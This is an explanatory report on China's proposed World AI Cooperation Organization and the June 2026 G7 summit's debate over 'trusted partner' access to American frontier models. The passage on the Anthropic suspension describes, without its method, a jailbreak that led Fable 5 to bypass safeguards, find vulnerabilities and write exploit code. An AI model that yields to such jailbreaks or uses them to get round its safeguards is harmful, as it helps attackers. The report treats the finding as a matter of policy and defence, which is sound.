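# China's push for a World AI Cooperation Organization and the June 2026 G7 summit

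## How China came to propose a world AI organization, 2023 to May 2026

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding treaty in July 2026. On 17 June 2026, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was accelerating its preparations and that all parties were welcome to join (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). That day, the Group of Seven (G7), the yearly forum of the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada, was ending a summit in Evian, France, to which it had not invited China. Quartz (2026) reported that the G7 governments had debated a framework that would limit access to American AI systems to countries they trusted as allies.

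### Models, chips and treaties

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The company that builds one usually keeps it on its own computers and sells access over the internet, so it can refuse a customer or cut one off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that power by publishing the model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then download, run and alter the model, even if the developer keeps the training data and methods secret. When Chinese officials say "open source", they usually mean open-weight models as well. The best-known Chinese example is the model that the start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025, which matched leading American systems although the company worked with less advanced chips (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*).

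DeepSeek had to use weaker chips because of export controls, which are government rules that restrict the supply of goods, software or services to foreign countries or persons. The United States has used these controls for years to keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers. The administration of President Joe Biden relied heavily on chip controls, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on security policy. In January 2025 it went further and proposed rules on access to computing power worldwide, which drew protests from allies and partners. President Donald Trump withdrew the rules.

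An intergovernmental organization is a body that states create by treaty and belong to as members. The treaty normally gives it a headquarters, a staff, a budget and a procedure for taking decisions. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that works on telecommunications standards, is one example. The G7 is not one, because it has no founding treaty, and its leaders' statements are not legally binding. A UN General Assembly resolution on a subject like AI is also only a recommendation. Most of what China put forward before July 2025 was similarly non-binding, so a government could welcome it while committing itself to almost nothing. To join an organization, a government has to sign a treaty, usually ratify it (formally agree to be bound by it), and perhaps contribute money.

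### The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023

President Xi Jinping announced the first of the Chinese initiatives, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023 in a keynote speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for China's partners in its overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Its text is a short list of principles (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

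Equality between states is close to being the text's central theme. China called for every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, to have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also asked for AI technology to be publicly available under open-source terms. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but this description closely fits the American chip controls.

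A separate paragraph on sovereignty says that anyone supplying AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and strictly obey its laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's social system and social order. A small state worried about foreign interference can read this as protection, while a government that censors its citizens can read it as requiring foreign suppliers to censor too, since local law includes censorship law. Both readings are fair, and both recur in nearly every later dispute over China's intentions.

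The Initiative's safety proposals are broad and not very specific. China proposed a risk-based system of testing and assessment, asked developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, and wanted AI to always remain under human control. It also asked major countries for "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, a subject missing from its two later action plans.

The Initiative's last sentence is the most relevant to WAICO. In it, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about establishing an international institution to govern AI, but did not propose one. The Initiative gives no design, headquarters, funding or date for such a body, and the UN is the only setting it mentions.

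### The UN resolution and the capacity-building plan, 2024

Nine months later China brought one strand of this programme, help for developing countries, to the UN General Assembly. On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) without a vote, resolving to bridge the AI divide between and within countries. Diplomats use "capacity building" to mean training, equipment, data and advice that help a country develop and use AI itself. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted that a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI had come first, so the timing of China's resolution was a reply of sorts to Washington. The Assembly had adopted the US-led resolution in March and reaffirmed it in the preamble to the Chinese one.

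The resolution omits much of the sharper wording of 2023. It replaces the protest against exclusive groups with a milder concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development and cooperation. The Assembly encouraged richer countries to transfer technology, but "on mutually agreed terms", so no company has to share its technology. It also coupled equal opportunity with respect for intellectual property, and noted the potential risks of open-source software and open models alongside their benefits. The resolution mentions human rights repeatedly, a phrase that does not appear in the 2023 Initiative or in the two action plans China issued in 2024 and 2025.

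The resolution created no new body or fund. It mostly "encourages" and "calls upon", and its only firm request is for the UN Secretary-General to report on developing countries' difficulties, within existing resources. It expressly excludes military AI. Countries had little to object to, so the broad support is unsurprising. Wang Yi counted 143 co-sponsoring states. That count is good evidence that developing countries want help with AI and that China can assemble a majority around such help, but weak evidence of how many of them would join a Chinese-led organization.

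Wang gave the figure in a speech at a UN meeting in September 2024, published as *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024), and also announced what China itself would do. The *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out five goals and ten Chinese actions. The goals cover digital infrastructure, the use of AI in industry and farming, training, data, and safety. On safety, China wanted AI risk assessment frameworks that work across borders, developed under the UN and taking developing countries' interests into account.

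In nine of the ten actions, China says it is "ready to" do something with partners, such as build joint laboratories, cooperate on models for health care and poverty reduction, or develop language data. The plan's only numerical target is for China to hold ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. China had already held a first workshop in Shanghai with the UN Secretariat, and Wang said it drew participants from nearly 40 countries. The plan sets no budget and offers no chips, cloud computing or access to any named model.

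These documents contain two early hints of WAICO. China said it was ready to set up "an international cooperation platform for AI capacity-building", without saying what kind of platform, and Wang proposed a "group of friends", an informal circle of UN members with a shared interest. China and Zambia co-chair the group, which has eighty members, counting both countries and UN entities, according to Basu (2026) in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Basu also says the group tabled the July resolution, but Wang proposed the group only in September, as a way to carry out that resolution. Smaller bodies followed. In January 2025 China opened an AI development and cooperation centre in Shanghai for BRICS, the grouping that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and there is a similar China–Laos centre.

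In September 2024, Wang still held the 2023 Initiative's position that an AI governance mechanism open to all countries should be established "within the U.N. framework".

### Li Qiang's proposal, 26 July 2025

Ten months later that position had shifted. On 26 July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai, and proposed a new global organization for cooperation on AI. *Premier Li Qiang* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, grouped the speech under the headings of universal access to AI, joint innovation and common governance. Li offered to share China's experience and products, especially with the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). He said China would join other countries in technical research and be more open with its open-source technology. He also said the risks of AI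 were causing widespread concern and insisted that it must remain a tool under human control. Reuters (2025) reported that Li also complained that governance was fragmented and said countries needed to coordinate.

Li's most widely repeated warning was that monopoly, controls and restrictions would make AI "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises", in the translation that Parwaz Radio's *China’s Premier takes aim at AI ‘Monopoly’ as US effort quickens* carried from Bloomberg. Bloomberg pointed out in *China Premier Warns of AI ‘Monopoly’ as US Effort Quickens* (2025) that Li named no country. But Li did mention the shortage of chips and limits on the exchange of talent, both of which Chinese companies had good reason to complain about. The argument for openness therefore also served China's interest in securing its own supply of semiconductors.

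The same day, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu gave the proposed organization its English name and acronym and set out three goals for it in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025).

The first goal was commercial and technical. WAICO would be a platform "connecting supply with demand" and would lower barriers to the movement of what Ma called production factors, which in Chinese economic policy normally include capital, labour, technology and data. The second goal was capacity building, for which Ma tied the organization to the 2024 resolution and China's own action plan of that year. The third was governance. China would use the organization to align countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards, and gradually build a widely agreed framework and standards, while respecting differences between national policies.

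These goals are hard to pursue together. A trade and training platform could start with a few dozen willing members and do some good even if the rest of the world ignored it. But rules and standards meant to be global need the participation of the countries where most frontier models are built, especially the United States. It is also unclear how members would align their rules while each kept its own. Ma's word "gradually" leaves room for the organization to begin with trade and training, which are easier.

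The proposed body's relation to the UN had also changed. The institution China had been willing to discuss in 2023 and the mechanism Wang had asked for in 2024 were both to be inside the UN. Ma promised to support the UN as the main channel of AI governance and to "complement" its work and that of its specialized agencies, which meant that the new organization would be separate. China gave no public reason for the change. A separate organization lets its sponsor choose the city, invite the first members and shape the founding text without taking a draft through the General Assembly.

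China gave few practical details. Xinhua, in *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), cited unnamed sources as saying that Shanghai was tentatively being considered as the headquarters and that China would discuss arrangements with countries willing to join. Wang and Wen (2025), in *总部考虑设在上海,欢迎各国参与筹备,中国倡议建立世界AI合作组织*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, acknowledged that the founding date and details had not yet been announced. There is no record of Li or Ma giving a list of interested states, a voting rule or a budget, and neither made clear whether the organization's standards would be binding.

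### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

The same conference issued a longer document, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). None of its thirteen points mentions WAICO. The plan's status is a little unclear. The ministry says the conference published it, and Ma thanked "all countries" for contributing to its adoption, but the published version lists no governments as having agreed to it. It is best read as a Chinese programme that foreign guests did not contest.

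Open source got half a sentence in 2023 and now has a full point. China called for cross-border open-source communities and secure platforms, shared technical and API documentation, and more compatibility between products, so that developers would not all pay to build the same thing. But it also said that open-source communities should have safety guidelines and a compliance system, and it limited the free flow to "non-sensitive technology resources". China did not define "sensitive", so any government, including China's, could use the phrase to hold back a model it thought too dangerous or too valuable.

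The plan backs dialogue among national standards bodies and a role for the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It calls on companies to help speed up standards for security, industry and ethics. A separate point on infrastructure calls for "a unified computing power standard system". Technical standards determine which equipment works together, and a manufacturer whose designs become the standard has an advantage wherever that standard applies. In *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), ANSI, the institute that coordinates standards in the United States, saw in the plan an ambition to shape global AI governance amid technological competition.

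The tenth point deals with safety. China proposed timely risk assessment, management by category and tier, a system for testing and evaluating AI, shared information on threats, and emergency response. It also wanted secure development standards, ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse, and more research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Data security would cover both the collection of training data and the generation of outputs. One of the more practical ideas, listed under capacity building, is to create platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments, so that one country would accept tests carried out in another.

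Most of this would look familiar in a Western safety document, but the plan has no mechanism for carrying it out. It has no threshold above which a model needs special treatment, no body to do the testing and no consequence for failing a test. It does not treat frontier models as a category, and it contains little about AI escaping human control beyond listing "controllability" among its principles.

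In the remaining points, China called for data centres, networks and clean power in the Global South, and raised the possibility of a global platform for sharing data with privacy protection. It proposed common standards for AI's use of energy and water. It said governments should take the lead in using reliable AI in hospitals, schools and transport and assess those systems regularly, and companies from different countries should talk to each other about safety and ethics. China again called the UN "the main channel" and endorsed the two mechanisms then taking shape there, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It dropped its open attack on exclusive groups and coercive measures from the written text, leaving only a mild wish to "reduce and remove technology barriers", but Li made the attack in person.

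### The American plan of the same week

Three days before Li spoke, the Trump administration had published its own programme, *America's AI Action Plan*. It begins by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its three pillars are faster innovation, domestic infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. Under the third, the administration wanted to turn the American lead in chips, data centres and models into a lasting alliance, while preventing adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation and investment.

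The White House's AI Action Plan combines exports with controls. According to Axios (2025), the administration meant to meet global demand by exporting the "full AI technology stack", from hardware upward. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* described Department of Commerce programmes to assemble these packages. The plan also tightens enforcement of chip controls and closes gaps in the controls on chipmaking machinery. CNAS saw this as a marked departure from Biden, who had put restriction first, because spreading American technology abroad was now a goal in its own right.

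The press immediately compared the two plans. *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*, a reprinted Reuters report, said Li's phrase "exclusive game" appeared to refer to American efforts to hold back China's progress. Wang and Wen cited Reuters' judgment that China was positioning itself as an alternative to the United States, and the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun's harsher judgment that the Chinese government wanted to lead international regulation.

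The two plans differ most on institutions. China called the UN the main channel and asked every country to help prepare a new organization. The American plan has the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" and makes its offer to "allies and partners". Like China, the White House encouraged open-source and open-weight AI, so the gap on open models is narrower than the usual picture of a closed America and an open China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed to the condition that such models be "founded on American values" and to an order for a federal agency to test Chinese frontier models for alignment with Communist Party directives. Both plans also include safety research. The American one covers interpretability, evaluation of the national security risks of frontier models, and biosecurity.

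Each government wanted other countries to build on its technology. They differed over which countries to invite and what to ask of them, and China had so far said very little about what it would ask.

### Xi takes up the proposal, autumn 2025

On 1 September 2025 Xi launched the Global Governance Initiative, a broader framework for the proposed AI organization. He did so in Tianjin, at a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security and economic grouping, and its guests. China Daily's *Xi unveils Global Governance Initiative at SCO* (2025) described it as Xi's fourth global initiative, after those on development, security and civilization. Xinhua (2025) listed five principles: equality, the rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real actions.

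Xi's Global Governance Initiative covered the international order as a whole, with AI as one field among many, but its language matched that of China's AI documents. Xi defended the authority of the UN and held that all states, regardless of size, strength and wealth, take part in global governance as equals. China Daily's *Xi proposes Global Governance Initiative at largest-ever SCO summit* quotes him as saying that the "house rules of a few countries" must not be imposed on others. The 2023 text on AI had said much the same about exclusive groups. Chinese officials could then present WAICO as one application of a general doctrine, as they did in June 2026, when Wang spoke about the organization at the launch of a white paper on global governance.

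Later in September, at a UN-related meeting on development, China added the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which concerns the integration of AI into economic and social development and the UN's development goals for 2030. By then China had produced five documents or proposals on international AI cooperation in under two years, most of which repeated large parts of earlier ones.

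Xi personally appealed for the organization on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the summit of APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies that includes both China and the United States. He gave it one sentence in his speech, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025). He said China hoped the body would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. In economics, a public good is something that everyone can use and nobody can be shut out of. Xi did not list any, and the rest of the speech covered other topics, including trade in data, green energy and ageing populations.

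The proposal had little detail and mattered mainly because of who made it. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) called it the first time China's top leader had formally put the idea to a multilateral summit, and claimed "a positive response from the international community". The summit's decisions suggest a more limited response. According to TechInformed, the leaders endorsed an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, a regional programme to build AI capacity. This let them support AI cooperation without taking a position on a headquarters in Shanghai. DW reported that China would host the next summit in Shenzhen in November 2026.

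### What outsiders could tell by May 2026

Ten months after Li's speech, the organization was still mostly an intention. In a study for Carnegie published on 21 May 2026, Basu called the proposal "light on logistical and administrative details" and said its functions and operation were unclear. The only known details were those Ma had announced in July 2025. Basu therefore reasoned from China's other conduct, and the most useful part of the study compares the proposal with China's diplomacy about the internet.

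When the web spread in the 1990s, American diplomats promoted an open, lightly regulated network that companies, engineers and civil groups would govern together with states. China disliked this arrangement but had too little influence to change it. It built the Great Firewall to block foreign content, and few other governments followed at first. China had more success selling equipment. Under the Digital Silk Road programme, Chinese companies sold 5G networks and facial recognition systems across Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, often at lower prices than Western suppliers, and Huawei became critical to several countries' systems. The equipment brought Chinese technical standards with it and, in Basu's view, gave China leverage. Some have also alleged that it contains backdoors for espionage.

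Basu argues that with AI China has moved beyond this approach and is working directly on norms and institutions. China would use WAICO to build agreement first among friendly states, which would then take it to the UN as a common position. WAICO would also connect the cooperation centres that China has opened with BRICS and Laos. In Basu's view, training programmes and diplomacy support each other, because the technology extends China's material power and the multilateral language makes its state-centred idea of governance respectable. Basu expects the result to favour state control over individual liberty.

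The prediction about the UN is plausible, since China had already gathered 143 co-sponsors for a resolution and a group of friends to follow it up. The claim about authoritarian norms is harder to establish from the documents. China's own plans offer some support, since they leave out human rights and emphasize sovereignty. But Basu describes the 2024 resolution as connecting AI with national sovereignty, although the resolution mentions human rights and never uses the word "sovereignty". China's drafts evidently change on their way through the UN. Until they saw the treaty, outsiders could not know whether drafts would also change in an organization that China hosts.

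Basu also warns that a Chinese company's language model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest, wherever it runs. This concern is strongest for services that the company operates itself, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, though a ministry with few engineers may never do so.

The internet is a mixed precedent, as Basu recognizes. Shutdowns, blocking and surveillance have spread to Iran and Russia, and also to democracies such as India and Indonesia, but mainly for domestic reasons and with little copying from China. A decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy has not persuaded developing countries to adopt a state-controlled model wholesale, though they bought the equipment. By May 2026 Basu saw the same pattern in AI. Governments used Chinese products selectively and sent people to Chinese seminars, but had not explicitly endorsed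 China's diplomatic push or backed the new institution. Many also saw value in human rights safeguards and wanted to keep dealing with China, the EU and the United States at once.

American policy was improving China's chances. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance put winning the race ahead of safety. A year later in New Delhi, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wanted to make sure "the world uses the American AI stack". In between, the administration cut staff and money for cyber diplomacy at the State Department, and early in 2026 it left two international groups, one that promotes rights online and one that helps countries build cyber defences. Basu is right that developing countries looking for training or a say in decisions were hearing more from China than from the United States, but goes too far in writing that the American plan's diplomacy is limited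 to countering China, since the plan also includes exports to allies and joint protection measures.

They did not yet know how valuable the seat would be. On 17 June 2026, the day of Wang's press conference, Fudan University still said only that preparations "will continue to move forward" at the Shanghai conference in July.

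## The G7 summit in Evian and access to American models, June 2026

Access to American AI came up at Evian because of a letter that the US Commerce Department had sent to Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, five days before Wang's press conference. On 9 June, Anthropic had released its newest model in two versions. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the general public, with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and other dangerous work. It reserved Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organizations that defend software against attack. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

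### The order of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before giving any foreigner access and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The licence rule also covered "deemed exports", the legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States.

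Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running. As written, the order cut off everyone who was not American, with no exception for allies. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 at once. No European bank had ever had access to Mythos, and the EU was still seeking access to study it, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

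The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. It had sent such letters fairly regularly about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as the legal website Just Security noted. Applying one to a chatbot was new. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Lutnick had stretched laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model.

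iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models or obtain them by diversion. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named the legal risk but not the facts behind it. Anthropic said it had received no specific details, and on 18 June members of Congress asked the department for the factual basis of its finding in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

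Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disclosed some of the facts at the end of the month. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the tests on weaker models and found that several, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is correct, a Chinese developer already offered the particular ability that worried the government. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

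Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It objected that this order met none of those conditions, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop all new releases.

### The lunch on 17 June

The G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June and spent most of their time on Ukraine and the Middle East. They discussed AI at a working lunch on the last day, which lasted about 110 minutes according to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), a commentary for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, calls it only the second formal summit session that G7 leaders have held with business executives. The first was with internet companies in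 2011.

Trump brought Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The executives included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and others from Meta and Salesforce. France had also invited smaller AI companies from the G7 countries other than the United States: Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Synthesia (Britain), Domyn (Italy) and Sakana AI (Japan). India's Sarvam AI came too. That makes twelve companies, though some reports counted eleven executives. The summit's five guest countries were India, Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea.

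No transcript of the lunch is public. The best-known claim about it comes from two unnamed people, who told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. By the same account, Amodei wanted the coalition to cover structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and joint work on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. Anthropic declined to comment. At the time of the lunch, the American government was keeping two of Anthropic's products off the market.

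In remarks released by OpenAI, Altman called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. His colleague Chris Lehane described a narrower forum to reporters. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), it would be for "the different democratic countries", led by the United States, and agreeing on standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. Under that arrangement, only some governments would write the global standards.

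POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* reports that China came up several times, according to notes one participant shared with the publication. Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, said afterwards that G7 countries and their allies had to band together to win the AI race against autocratic states. Arthur Mensch of Mistral said the group did not address the order against Anthropic "head-on" but approached it through the interdependence of supply chains.

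Mensch was also the most sceptical about standards. He told POLITICO that a company became unassailable outside its home country by owning and enforcing the standards, and that American firms tended to offer to write them at home and export them. China's plans for computing standards had raised much the same worry in the United States the year before. Aidan Gomez of Cohere instead said that democracies should make sure they produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

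### Nine statements and no communiqué

For the second year running, the G7 issued no communiqué, a single document setting out the leaders' agreed positions on the whole agenda. It published nine joint statements on separate subjects instead (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026, *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, headlined its report *G7 summit ends without communique, exposing deepening divisions*, and mentioned the nine texts further down. Citing the Japanese agency Kyodo, Xinhua added that the organizers had given up on a communiqué during the preparations to hide differences between the United States and its allies.

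French President Emmanuel Macron, the host, listed the nine texts at his closing press conference and said that all the G7 leaders had adopted all of them (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). The texts cover geopolitical issues, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical materials, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the online safety of minors. The absence of a communiqué shows division, but the leaders did agree on a text for each of these nine subjects.

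None of the nine documents is about AI. The main passage on AI is one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, banks and technology companies, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. Because of the latest advances in frontier models, they also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to exchange more information and look for good practice, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. News reports that the G7 had vowed closer coordination on AI rest largely on this paragraph. It contains no rule for frontier models and does not mention access to them. The leaders also called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage is about energy.

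The statement on minors covers AI more narrowly. The leaders asked companies to make chatbots safer for children, and the statement's guidance says recommendation systems should be built to reduce children's exposure to risks (G7, 2026). Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes another commitment, to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Bitter does not name its source, and the wording is in neither the growth statement nor the geopolitical one.

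The G7 leaders' written statements were cautious about China. The geopolitical statement names the country once, as a participant in an online summit on growth that Macron had held on 11 June. It also opposes any attempt to change the status quo by force in the East and South China Seas and across the Taiwan Strait. The growth statement does not name China. It urges countries with "large and persistent external surpluses" to strengthen demand at home, which Bertuzzi and colleagues read as an unmistakable reference to China, and it promises to address "the risk of technology leakage" without saying to whom. Macron was more direct at his press conference, where he told China to deal with overcapacity, excessive subsidies and weak consumption. The language about beating China in AI comes from people who were at the lunch and appears in neither statement.

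### What "trusted partner" access meant

The Financial Times first reported the idea of giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, which would exempt them from the ban on foreign nationals. Reuters confirmed it on 16 June through three diplomatic sources. Delegates had raised the idea with American officials, mainly Lutnick, on the margins of the summit's opening dinner.

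None of the reports names the person or government that proposed the formula. Macron led the talks with leaders and executives on the subject and planned to press for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) calls the formula a compromise, neither purely French nor a ready-made American concession. Most likely, the allies asked for an exemption and the United States was willing to discuss it.

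The countries it would cover were also undecided. One source told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. If the United States approved whole countries, a hospital or bank in an approved country could expect access. If it approved companies, it would choose the hospitals and banks one by one, and their governments would have no claim to access. European governments were lobbying to count as partners, according to The National (2026), which quoted diplomatic sources calling the talks "delicate and evolving". The models were "U.S. frontier models" in general, though only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were then under the ban.

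Nobody published any conditions for access. Lehane's remark about standards as a pathway to it suggests that meeting standards could be one, and Macron suggested another when he said that security agencies should first build a smooth relationship between governments. A month later, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman used a Financial Times article to propose an American-led body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries. By then, Amodei was asking for a US federal agency that could block a release, and Hassabis for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight.

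The leaders did not agree on a scheme at Evian. One of the diplomats had said beforehand that no statement was expected, and the summit produced no binding commitments on AI. Macron did announce a looser agreement. He said the participants would build a platform for a number of democracies to set common standards and share information about security, and that ministers would meet in September to finalize the work. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that he also expected progress on wider access within weeks. No joint text backs Macron's statements. Trump called the lunch "excellent" and said that the United States was leading China.

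Nine days later, on 26 June, Lutnick used the phrase with a different meaning when he wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. He dropped the licence requirement for the entities on an attached list, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This first official list of trusted partners consisted of major American firms and government agencies, according to Reddie (2026), and the permission extended to their foreign employees. The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited a preview of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the US government had approved.

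On 30 June the US government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was available so far only to a set of American organizations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to foreign members of Glasswing. Allies regained Fable 5 because the United States withdrew its order. No trusted partner scheme had come into force, and the settlement does not prevent the government from sending a similar letter in future.

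### Restriction and dependence

Supporters of restricted access can cite Anthropic's own claims about Mythos 5. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It also says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that someone will eventually find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. If every safeguard on a model may fail, the developer's main remaining protection is to choose who can use it. The developer has to make that choice before releasing the model to the public, since an attacker needs only a short time with such a model to do damage.

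The risks of theft and copying add to the case. Every additional place that runs a model gives spies another place to steal its parameters, and a customer can collect a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. Lutnick's worry about diversion is relevant because an intelligence service would probably seek access through a company in a friendly country. Also, if American models are months ahead of Chinese ones, a government that gives its own defenders early access can have them repair weaknesses before a rival state has the tools to find them.

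These arguments support limits on the most dangerous models better than they support the order of 12 June. Nationality is a poor test of danger, because it excludes Canadian security teams but not American criminals. The ban also covered Fable 5, in which Anthropic had blocked most of the risky abilities. The head start is worth more if allies share it, because their banks and power grids are connected to American ones. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made this point at the lunch, saying that "our financial systems are interconnected". Diplomats told The National that if Washington did not want China to catch up, it should exchange innovations with trusted partners.

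The allies' deeper worry was depending on a supplier that could cut them off. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told the Associated Press that the episode showed how Europe or Canada could end up in "an extremely vulnerable position". Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, cited in Osmonbekov's *Making China the elephant in the room* (2026), called it the start of an era in which the United States uses AI as a weapon against its traditional allies. According to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026), Macron thought it "a good thing" that Washington recognized the danger of these models but "a bad thing" that its reaction was in some respects "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

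A trusted partner scheme would relieve the immediate problem without ending the dependence, since a government could still remove a country from its list. Building an alternative is slow. The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the world's computing power, according to Stanford University figures cited by Osmonbekov, and nearly eight in ten of the AI companies founded in the G7 in the previous year were American. The European Commission planned large computing centres and laws to support its own chip and cloud industries, but critics said Europe was years behind. Europe also relies on China for critical minerals. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought that losing either the minerals or the models would be close to catastrophic, and that European governments felt they had to solve both problems.

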